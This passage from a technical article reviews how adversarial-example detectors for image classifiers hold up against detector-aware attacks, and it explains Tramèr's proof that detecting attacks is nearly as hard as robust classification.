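With the ordinary classifier and an FPR of 5%, protection falls from 99.3% to between 21% and 23% when the attack also targets the score. Raising the FPR to 50% increases protection to between 69% and 75%, but random flagging would stop half of the attacks at that rate. The system also correctly labels only 48.7% of clean images at that setting. At an FPR of 25%, Yun and colleagues quote 19.45% for BEYOND, which compares altered copies of an image, and 18.97% for a detector by Chengzhi Mao and colleagues. Both are below the 25% that random flagging would achieve.

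The fixed-attack column gives percentages of all attacked images, while the detector-aware columns give percentages of only the images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. This difference hardly affects the comparison. At an FPR of 5%, fixed PGD got 0.73% of all images past the system. The classifier had labelled 92.49% of images correctly, so the rate among those is at most 0.79%. If images that the classifier already mislabelled count as failures, RLT protects at most 19% to 22% of all test images from the detector-aware attack.

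These low figures may still be too high. At every FPR in the table, the attack was most effective at λ = 1, the largest value tested, so a larger weight might be more effective. At λ = 1 and an FPR of 5%, the results of the five runs had a standard deviation of eight points, and an attacker who can try several times would keep the best result for each image.

The choice of attack also matters. Under Orthogonal-PGD, where the ranking of RLT and BEYOND reversed as the budget grew, RLT's robust accuracy at 8/255 was 33.70%, at least ten points higher than under the weighted attack. Combining two scores did help against Orthogonal-PGD, since removing either RT or LT left robust accuracy at only about 17% at an FPR of 5%.

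Yun and colleagues also examined whether the attacker's two goals conflict. For 1,000 images on which PGD had succeeded, they compared the direction that raises the classifier's loss with the direction that lowers the RT score. The median cosine between the two directions was −0.76, where −1 means exactly opposite, and the cosine was negative for 99.8% of the images. For clean images, the median was close to zero.

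The conflict makes RT harder to evade but doesn't prevent evasion. An attacker only needs a wrong label, so they can accept less than the highest possible loss to get a lower score. LT had no such conflict, as the median cosine was slightly positive (0.09).

### RLT with adversarial training

Attaching RLT to an adversarially trained classifier raised robust accuracy at an FPR of 5% from about 22% to about 93%. One likely reason is that such a classifier makes the attacker use more of the budget to change the label, which leaves less of it for lowering the score.

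It is unclear how much of the 93% comes from the detector, because the results for this attack include only system robust accuracy, not the label-change or evasion rates. With adversarial training, BEYOND's quoted figure at an FPR of 25% rises from 19.45% to 93.20%, close to RLT's 94–95%. The figure for Mao and colleagues' detector rises from 18.97% to 75.09%. Since all three improve by more than 40 points, the classifier probably accounts for much of the gain.

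A separate table gives results for RLT with three adversarially trained classifiers. One of them has a robust accuracy of 55.88% on its own and 83.08% with the detector, ten points below the 93% in the first test. The table includes all attacked images, even those that the classifier mislabelled before the attack, so a mislabelled image that the detector accepts lowers the 83% but doesn't affect the 93%.

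This difference could explain the whole gap. Suppose the classifier labels 85% of clean images correctly and the system protects 93.3% of those. They contribute 79.3 points to the total, so the system would reach 83.1% by flagging or correctly labeling only about a quarter of the other 15%. But Yun and colleagues don't state an FPR for the second table or say whether it uses the same classifier, so the two results may also describe different systems.

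The second table does allow a closer look at the detector. Subtracting the classifier's robust accuracy from the system's gives the share of images that were both mislabelled and flagged. From this, the TPR can be split into two groups:

| Classifier alone | TPR | System robust accuracy | Flagged among mislabelled images | Flagged among correctly labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.84% | 72.13% | 77.44% | 75.8% | 22.4% |
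| 12.71% | 63.74% | 74.57% | 70.9% | 14.8% |
| 55.88% | 73.03% | 83.08% | 61.7% | 82.0% |

With the most robust classifier, RLT flagged 82% of the attacked images that the classifier still labeled correctly but only 62% of those it mislabeled. The overall TPR of 73% therefore overstates what the detector adds. If RLT had flagged correctly labeled and mislabeled images at the same rate, the system would have reached 88.1%.

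### Signs of a failed test

When a detector does well against a detector-aware attack, the tester has to find out whether the detector is strong or the attack is weak. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) recommends attacking each detector directly, checking that the changes stay within the budget, and reporting how often the attack succeeds.

A common cause of weak attacks is gradient masking, in which the gradients give the attacker little guidance even though successful changes exist. Changing the attack can reveal the problem:

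| Change to the attack | Suspicious result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| more steps | protection doesn't fall, even though the first attack was short | a longer search should find more successful changes |
| larger budget | protection rises | a larger budget allows every smaller change |
| unlimited budget | many images remain protected | the attacker could substitute a clean image of another class |
| no use of gradients | the attack does more damage | the gradient attack has more information and should do at least as well |

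If adding steps barely changes the result, the attack may be stuck, or it may already have found nearly everything it can. Yin and colleagues' results were nearly flat between 40 and 500 steps, which fits either explanation. Testing with an unlimited attack budget makes it easier to tell which is true, and this is how Joe and colleagues' tests exposed the failed attack on MNIST.

A gradient-free attack is a useful check only if it also targets the detector. Yun and colleagues ran SimBA, which tries small changes to the image and keeps those that help, with 1,000 queries per image. It lowered the robust accuracy of the undefended classifier to 5.54%, while the system with RLT stayed at 97.62% at an FPR of 5%. The attack used the classifier's outputs but never the detector's score, so it was not adapted to the detector and could reveal masked gradients only in the classifier. To check RLT for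 masked gradients, a tester would have to run SimBA with access to the score as well and compare the result with the 21% to 23% from the gradient-based attack.

### Detectors trained on detector-aware attacks

If a detector fails against attacks that target it, a developer can train it on such attacks. Lapid and colleagues do this in a method called RADAR. Their detector is a separate image network with two outputs, clean and attacked, which they first train on clean and PGD-attacked images. They then attack the classifier and the current detector together with Orthogonal-PGD, and train the detector on the resulting images plus an equal number of clean ones. They repeat this for 20 passes through the training data and leave the classifier unchanged throughout.

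These results are for Orthogonal-PGD on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, twice the usual budget. The success rate is the share of attacks that both fool the classifier and evade the detector when the detector's false positive rate is 5%.

| Detector network | AUROC before | AUROC after | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 97% | 4% |
| VGG-13 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 97% | 0% |
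| VGG-16 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 37% | 0% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 96% | 5% |
| ResNet-34 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 96% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 81% | 0% |

Retraining raised the detectors' average AUROC from 0.13 to 0.98. The average was also 0.98 under a second detector-aware attack not used in training, and 0.99 under fixed PGD. Most detectors kept an AUROC of at least 0.99 when the attack targeted a classifier other than the one used in their training. The VGG-16 detector resisted many attacks even before retraining, but the same design had an AUROC of 0.00 on two other datasets. Its CIFAR-10 result may therefore be due more to a weak attack than to a better detector.

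At 8/255 and an FPR of 5%, Lapid and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 99.8% under Orthogonal-PGD, compared with 33.7% for RLT in Yun and colleagues' test. The attack needs a close look because the improvement is so large and there are several warning signs.

Measured protection rises slightly with the attack budget, from a robust accuracy of 99.2% at 0.01 to 99.8% at 8/255, and the same trend appears over a wider range of budgets. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the success rate of Orthogonal-PGD was at most 5% at 16/255 but reached 17% for at least one combination of detector and budget. Lapid and colleagues interpret the trend as better detection of larger changes. But an attacker with a budget of 16/255 can also make smaller changes, so if the 17% came from a smaller budget, as the trend suggests, the attack's true success rate against that detector at 16/255 is at least 17%.

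Lapid and colleagues also chose a coarse step size of 0.03, about 7.7/255, so an attack at 16/255 can cross a pixel's whole allowed range in five steps. RADAR's detectors may have learned to recognise coarse steps, as one of Yin and colleagues' detectors did. A test with much smaller steps could settle the question.

The attacker's loss is consistent with this result. Before retraining, it fell to nearly zero within a few steps, whereas afterwards it levelled off after a few steps at values several orders of magnitude higher. A strong detector would produce this curve, but so would a stuck attack, and these tests can't distinguish between the two because all their attacks rely on gradients. Retraining clearly stops the attacks that had defeated the original detectors, but 99.8% is best read as an upper limit.

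### A second network that checks the label

Vashagh and Razavi-Far train a second network, called the verifier, to check the classifier's label. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to give attacked images their original labels. The detector's score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's label. If the classifier labels an image "truck" and the verifier gives that class a probability of 0.10, the score is 0.90. Each class has its own threshold, set to flag about 5% of the clean images that the classifier assigns to that class.

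The training attacks, all within a budget of 8/255, are designed to make the classifier output a chosen wrong class, make the verifier fail to recognize the true class, and make the classifier's internal activations resemble those of clean images of the wrong class.

The third aim uses what Vashagh and Razavi-Far call activation signatures. For each class, they select up to 256 activations that best distinguish genuine members from attacked images the classifier assigns to that class. The signature records each activation's typical value and spread in clean images, and they treat an attack as better hidden the closer its activations are to these values. They use the signatures only during training. After that, each image passes once through the classifier and once through the verifier.

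For each test, they collected 1,000 successful attacks on CIFAR-10 images that the classifier had labelled correctly, with 100 for each target class. All the attacks also targeted the verifier. The results are averages over three training runs:

| Attack | Limit on the change | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | Accepted at the class thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, used in training | 8/255 | 79.1% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
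| PGD with automatic step size | 8/255 | 79.1% | 38.6% | 57.5% |
| AutoAttack, then detector-aware PGD | 8/255 | 79.2% | 39.0% | 57.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner type | L2 distance of 3.0 | 64.5% | 2.7% | 95.6% |

The last column is an evasion rate because it counts only images whose label the attack changed. At least 96.4% of the attacks changed the label to the intended class, so the joint success rate under PGD was between 55% and 57%, and system robust accuracy between 43% and 45%.

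That is about twice RLT's figure without adversarial training, but the attacker's task was harder because each attack had to produce one particular wrong label, while any wrong label counted as a success against RLT. The protection is probably lower against an attacker who can aim for any wrong label.

Simpler detectors did far worse when the attack targeted their scores. Four of them, including one based on the classifier's confidence and a simplified Mahalanobis detector, had AUROCs between 0.006 and 0.030 and accepted at least 98% of the attacked images. Under fixed PGD, Osakabe and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.983 for a Mahalanobis detector.

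The three attacks at 8/255 give results within half a point of each other, which suggests that the attack used in training isn't a special case. But all three use gradients to get past the verifier, so they could share a weakness. The large drop under the fourth attack comes partly from its larger budget, not only from the different way of measuring distance. Its L2 limit of 3.0 allows much larger changes overall, since changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74.

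The signatures didn't improve detection. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left them out, the AUROC under PGD rose from 79.1% to 83.2% and the evasion rate fell from 57.2% to 51.1%, though the signatures did make the verifier more accurate on clean images. The protection comes from training on detector-aware attacks. In a separate comparison, removing that training cut the AUROC from 81.7% to 1.0% and raised the evasion rate from 53.8% to 99.8%.

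### Detector-aware attacks on a batch test

Zhou and colleagues designed USAD to test batches of images, so an attacker has to make the whole batch resemble a set of clean images. Small differences that are hard to detect in one image can add up over many.

Zhou and colleagues used a version of PGD that raises the classifier's loss while reducing the difference that the test measures. They attacked USAD and, separately, each of its two measures: the spread of the images' features and the features' response to added noise. The table shows the share of fully attacked CIFAR-10 batches that raised an alarm at 4/255, with a false alarm rate of about 5%:

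| Images in the batch | USAD, fixed PGD | USAD, detector-aware PGD | Feature spread alone, detector-aware PGD | Response to noise alone, detector-aware PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 81.8% | 18.6% | 38.8% |
| 20 | 100% | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.4% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 41.6% | 76.8% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.4% | 91.4% |

Under fixed PGD, feature spread detected every batch of ten, while the response to noise detected 48.6%. The response to noise was the better measure under the detector-aware attack, so a comparison using only the fixed attack would have favored the measure that is easier to evade. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker can restore a normal spread fairly easily, but has more trouble making the features stable under noise while keeping the wrong labels.

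The combined test recovers fully with 30 images, but these results are for an attacker who fills the whole batch with attacked images at half the customary budget. An attacker who knows about the test could also send attacked images more slowly, so that most of each batch is clean. Mostly clean batches made USAD miss many attacks even under fixed PGD. The alarm rate doesn't measure how many attacked images were still misclassified, so it can't be converted into system robust accuracy.

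## Checking a detection claim against robust classifiers

Testing a detector with stronger and stronger attacks takes skill and time, but its published results allow a quicker check. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that withstands every change of up to ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands every change of up to ε/2. The classifier would be far too slow to use, but researchers know fairly well how robust the best classifiers are. If a detector's results imply a much more robust classifier than these, the detector is probably less robust than claimed.

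Tramèr illustrates this with two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with a claimed robust accuracy of 90% at 4/255. Defence B can also reject images, and its developers report 90% at 8/255. Apart from speed, the two claims are equivalent. Specialists would doubt A at once, because the best comparable classifier in 2022 reached only about 79% at 4/255. B sounds more plausible, because many researchers think detection is easier than classification.

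### Robust accuracy with detection

The comparison needs a measure that counts both false alarms and missed attacks. Let f(x) be the system's output for an image x, which is either a label or ⊥, the symbol for a rejection. The system succeeds on a clean image x with correct label y if

f(x) = y, and f(x̂) is either y or ⊥ for every x̂ within ε of x

Robust accuracy with detection is the share of test images on which the system succeeds. The system fails on an image if any allowed change to it yields a wrong label that the system accepts, even if no known attack finds that change.

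A detector that rejects everything has a system robust accuracy of 100%, but its robust accuracy with detection is 0% because it also rejects every clean image. For a classifier that can't reject inputs, robust accuracy with detection is the same as ordinary robust accuracy.

### From a detector to a classifier

Images made only of pure black and pure white pixels, with values of 0 and 1, show where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a detector rejects any image that contains a grey pixel. An attacker with a budget below 1 can't turn black into white, so every pixel they change becomes grey and the detector catches every attack. A classifier can't reject images, but it can round each pixel to 0 or 1 before choosing a label, which undoes every change below 0.5. At 0.5, black and white pixels can become the same grey, and rounding fails. (Real MNIST digits have some grey pixels along the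 strokes, so neither rule works exactly on them.)

Error-correcting codes follow the same pattern. If a sender sends each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn 000 into 111. But the receiver can correct only one, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer.

Tramèr's construction does the same with any detector. Given an image x̂ that someone may have attacked, the new classifier works like this:

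1. Run the system with the detector on x̂. If it accepts the image, output its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and output the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

With the black-and-white detector, step 2 amounts to rounding x̂, because when ε is just below 1, the rounded image is the only black-and-white image that can lie within ε/2 of x̂.

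To see why the construction works in general, take a clean image x on which the system succeeds at ε, and suppose an attacker moves it to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the system accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the system rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find a different image x′ first. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third, so

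d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

This puts x′ within ε of x as well. Since the system accepts x′, its label must be correct.

If a pixel has a value of 128 out of 255 and ε is 8/255, the attacker can raise the value by ε/2, to 132. The search then covers values from 128 to 136, all within 8 levels of the original.

The new classifier is therefore right wherever the system with the detector succeeds, so its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least the system's robust accuracy with detection at ε. Its clean accuracy is also at least as high, because it assigns the same label as the system to every clean image the system accepts and may correctly label some that the system rejects.

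The classifier is so slow because of the search. At an ε/2 of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels, which gives about 10^2931 images to check. A gradient method would be faster, but it might miss the accepted images.

A tester could still run a rough version, using PGD starting from x̂ to lower the detector's score. If this produces an image that is accepted but given the wrong label, the tester has successfully attacked the detector, because that image is within ε of the clean one.

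The proof needs only the triangle inequality, so it also works for L2 distance. It doesn't cover adversarial patches, which replace a small region of the image. The usual measure of a patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

### From a classifier to a detector

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε. The detector runs the classifier on the input image, then searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that gets a different label. If it finds one, it rejects the input. Otherwise it outputs the classifier's label.

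Suppose the classifier is robust on a clean image x with label y. Nothing within ε/2 of x gets a different label, so the detector accepts x and labels it correctly. Now suppose an attacker moves x to x̂, up to ε away, and the detector accepts x̂ with some label. Every image within ε/2 of x̂ must then have that label. The image halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so it has the label of x̂ and also the label y. The two labels are therefore the same, and the attack has failed. (L-infinity and L2 distance always provide such a halfway image, though not every measure of distance does.)

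This construction lowers clean accuracy, unlike the one that turns a detector into a classifier. The detector accepts a clean image only if no change of up to ε/2 would alter its predicted label, so the system's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. For example, turning the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench into a detector for attacks at 16/255 would lower its clean accuracy from 93.68% to at most 73.71%, its robust accuracy at 8/255.

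### Adding up the errors

Few papers report robust accuracy with detection, but the usual figures give a lower bound. The system can fail on an image because the classifier mislabels the clean version, the detector flags the clean version, or the detector misses the attacked version. Adding the three rates may count some images twice, but it doesn't leave any out. This gives

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (FPR + FNR + clean error)

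The false negative rate (FNR) is 1 − TPR, and the clean error is 1 minus the classifier's clean accuracy. The reader then compares the result with the robust accuracy of the best known classifier at half the attack budget.

The bound usually understates the detector's implied robustness. It counts a clean image twice if the classifier mislabels it and the detector also flags it, and it counts a missed attack as a failure even if the classifier still gives the right label. If the bound already looks too good, this strengthens the case for doubting the detection claim.

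If a paper reports system clean accuracy (S) and system robust accuracy (R), both as shares of all test images, the reader can avoid these two problems by using

robust accuracy with detection ≥ S + R − 1

An AUROC alone isn't enough for the check because it doesn't specify an FPR or FNR and doesn't include the classifier's errors. Tramèr therefore excluded papers that report only an AUROC.

The ROC curve shows how little an AUROC guarantees. Suppose FPR + FNR is at least s at every threshold. At an FPR of 0, the curve is then at least s below the top of the graph, and this gap can shrink no faster than the FPR grows. The area above the curve therefore contains a triangle with two sides of length s, whose area is s²/2. Since the whole area above the curve is 1 − AUROC, at least one threshold must have

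FPR + FNR ≤ √( 2 × (1 − AUROC) )

The table applies this to a classifier with a clean error of 7.51%, the figure for the ResNet-110 used with RLT:

| AUROC | Highest possible FPR + FNR at the best threshold | Guaranteed robust accuracy with detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 44.7% | 47.8% |
| 0.95 | 31.6% | 60.9% |
| 0.99 | 14.1% | 78.3% |
| 0.999 | 4.5% | 88.0% |

At 8/255, the robust accuracy to beat in 2022 was about 79%. Even to a reader who knew the clean error, an AUROC would have been suspicious by itself only above about 0.991. An AUROC of 0.99 would not have been, although it is compatible with a robust accuracy much higher than 79%.

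### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors. For CIFAR-10, he compared them with a classifier by Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues, trained without external data. He attacked this classifier with one of the PGD variants in AutoAttack. Running all four AutoAttack attacks could only have lowered its accuracy, so the comparison, if anything, favors the detectors.

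Several of the detectors have appeared in earlier sections, including those of Grosse and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, and the methods of Hendrycks and Gimpel in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*. Ma and Liu check whether a network's internal values follow patterns seen in clean images. Roth and colleagues use a statistical test, Li and colleagues use generative classifiers, and Jha and colleagues look at which parts of the image drive the prediction. Yu and colleagues test how the prediction responds to further changes. These are the L-infinity results:

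| Dataset | Detector | Epsilon | Implied robust accuracy with detection, at least | Best classifier at half of epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Grosse and colleagues | 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ma and Liu | 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Roth and colleagues | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lee and colleagues | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues | 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
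| ImageNet | Ma and Liu | 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| ImageNet | Jha and colleagues | 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | Hendrycks and Gimpel | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | Yu and colleagues | 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

The claim for Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector implies that a classifier exists with at least 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, but the best known classifier reached 59%. The detectors of Roth and Jha pass the check. Yu and colleagues' detector fails by only two points, which gives little reason for suspicion.

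With the L2 results included, 12 of the 14 detectors imply a better classifier than any known at the time. LID, for example, implies a robust accuracy of 99% on MNIST at an L2 budget of 2.1, where the best classifier reached 72%.

None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's suggestion that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is suspect if its method seems to yield a much stronger result that the paper never discusses.

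The figures are inflated mainly because most of the developers tested only fixed attacks. But the check can also expose a weak detector-aware attack. Jayaram Raghuram and colleagues used a detector-aware attack on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 4.0 and reported an FNR of at most 19% at an FPR of at most 20%. Subtracting these rates and the 5% clean error from 100% gives an implied robust accuracy of at least 56% at half the budget, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

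On MNIST, their results imply at least 74% at an L2 budget of 8.9. That budget is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so the attack must have missed changes that would have worked.

### The check applied to RLT

Yun and colleagues report that RLT detected 99.27% of adversarial examples from fixed PGD at 8/255, with an FPR of 5%. The errors add up to 5 + 0.73 + 7.51 = 13.24%, so robust accuracy with detection is at least 86.8%. The measured system accuracies give a slightly higher bound of 88.70 + 99.27 − 100 = 88.0%. Both bounds are well above the 79% that the best classifier in Tramèr's paper reached at 4/255.

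Classifiers have improved since 2022, but a current record at 4/255 is hard to establish. The RobustBench lists that Bunzel used cover CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and at an L2 budget of 0.5, but not at 4/255. Hou and Liu (2026) report recent figures at 4/255 in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*. They trained a single network for many budgets by giving it the expected budget as an extra input. Under 20 steps of PGD at 4/255, the ResNet-18 version labelled 66.4% of images correctly and the WideResNet-28-10 version labelled 68.9% correctly. These networks are of ordinary size, and both figures are at least ten points below Tramèr's yardstick.

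The leading RobustBench network should do much better. Its robust accuracy at 4/255 must lie between its 73.71% at 8/255 and its clean accuracy of 93.68%, and the midpoint of that range is 83.7%. When Hou and Liu trained ordinary networks at 8/255, accuracy at 4/255 was about two points above the midpoint between clean accuracy and accuracy at 8/255, so a reasonable guess for the leading network is about 86%.

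By that standard, RLT's 88.0% is only slightly too good. But the leading network may be too strong a comparison, because it was trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images. Tramèr's construction needs no training data beyond what the detector and its classifier used, so the fairest comparison is with a classifier trained on the same data.

The result of the check also depends on the attack. Under AutoAttack at the same budget and FPR, RLT's system robust accuracy was 88.86%, which guarantees only 88.70 + 88.86 − 100 = 77.6%. That is below even the 2022 yardstick, so a reader using the AutoAttack figures would have found nothing suspicious. But under detector-aware PGD, RLT protected at most 22% of test images. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust.

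The comparison is more reliable for detectors tested at 16/255, because half of that budget is 8/255, the one RobustBench uses. At 16/255 and an FPR of 5%, Orthogonal-PGD succeeded at most 5% of the time against the CIFAR-10 detectors that Lapid and colleagues retrained with RADAR. Subtracting both rates from 100% gives an implied robust accuracy at 8/255 of at least 90% minus the classifier's clean error.

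To bring this down to 73.71%, the classifier would have to mislabel at least 16% of clean images. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers usually mislabel far fewer. RADAR's results therefore seem to imply a slow classifier far more robust than any on the leaderboard, which is another reason to suspect that the attack was too weak.

### When a suspicious result could be right

A detector that fails the check may still be as good as its developers report, but then they have also found a classifier more robust than any known, though a very slow one. How unlikely this is depends on whether far more computation could make a classifier much more robust.

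Tramèr knows of no way to achieve this, and the evidence he cites suggests that data matter more than computation. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for one synthetic task, a more robust classifier needs more training data regardless of computing power. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can also reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images. The remaining errors occur on new images, so a lack of computation doesn't seem to be their cause. The constructed classifier also uses its extra computation only when it labels an image, and a developer with unlimited computation for training should be able to do better.

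Researchers have designed artificial tasks for which a robust classifier exists but would take an infeasible amount of computation to learn. Tramèr doubts that classifying photographs is like this, because people recognise photographs quickly and small changes don't seem to fool people.

The check also treats a fixed attack as the worst case. The theorem requires the detector to withstand every allowed perturbation, but a published FNR covers only the perturbations that one attack produced. RLT can therefore catch 99% of fixed PGD images without implying anything about robust classifiers. If someone used RLT to build Tramèr's classifier, the search could find an accepted image with a wrong label that fixed PGD did not generate.

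The check therefore tests the stronger claim that the detector is robust at that budget, and can't show that a reported TPR is wrong. A developer who claims only to detect a particular attack doesn't have to explain why there has been no matching breakthrough in robust classification.

### Certified detection

Certified defences avoid the problem of weak attacks. For each image it certifies, such a defence provides a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can defeat it. Tramèr compared a certified detector by Fatemeh Sheikholeslami and colleagues with a certified classifier by Huan Zhang and colleagues, both on CIFAR-10:

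| Detector's budget | Detector, certified robust accuracy with detection | Classifier's budget | Classifier, certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

By the converse theorem, the classifier's 39% at 4/255 implies that a slow detector with 39% at 8/255 exists. The actual detector comes within two percentage points of this and is fast enough to use. Tramèr thinks the close match supports his view that, with current methods, detecting attacks at a given budget is about as hard as classifying correctly at half that budget. Two pairs of results are limited evidence, but a weak attack could not have inflated them.

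A certified classifier also allows a practical version of the converse construction. The system tries to prove that no nearby image has a different label, instead of searching for one, and rejects the input if the proof fails. Some proofs fail even though the label is stable, so this system rejects more clean images than the exact search would.

A certified detector that beat the best certified classifier would be less surprising than an uncertified detector that beat the best uncertified classifier, because slow computation helps with certification but there is no sign yet that it makes classifiers more robust. With unlimited time, anyone could certify an adversarially trained network by checking every image within the attack budget.

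### Limits that carry over to detectors

Adversarial training typically lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by seven or eight points, and using a detector instead may not avoid this loss. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that for certain tasks, no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. Tramèr's theorem extends this limit to detectors, although at a larger attack budget.

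Suppose that for some task, every classifier with a clean error of at most α has a robust error of at least β at a budget of ε. If a system with a detector had a clean error of at most α, counting rejections as errors, and a robust error with detection below β at 2ε, Tramèr's construction would turn it into a classifier with a clean error of at most α and a robust error below β at ε. That would contradict the assumption, so every system with a detector and a clean error of at most α must have a robust error with detection of at least β at 2ε.

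For example, if every classifier with a clean error of at most 5% had a robust error of at least 40% at 4/255, the same limit would apply to detectors at 8/255. A detector with that clean error could still have a robust error below 40% at 4/255.

Tramèr's paper gives the detector's budget as ε/2 instead of 2ε, which doesn't follow from his theorem. A task with two images, one all black and one all white, is a counterexample. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn both images into the same grey square, so if the two are equally common, every classifier has a robust error of at least 50%. If ε/2 were right, every detector that classifies both clean images correctly would have an error of at least 50% at a budget of 0.25. But a detector that rejects any image with grey pixels makes no errors at any budget below 1. At a budget of 1, which is 2ε, the attacker can turn black into white and the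 detector fails.

Some other limits on classifiers apply to detectors in the same way. These include Schmidt and colleagues' result that robustness needs more training data, and Tramèr and Dan Boneh's proof of a trade-off between robustness to different types of attack. Proofs that a task requires too much computation don't carry over, because a fast detector would imply only a slow classifier, which those proofs don't rule out.
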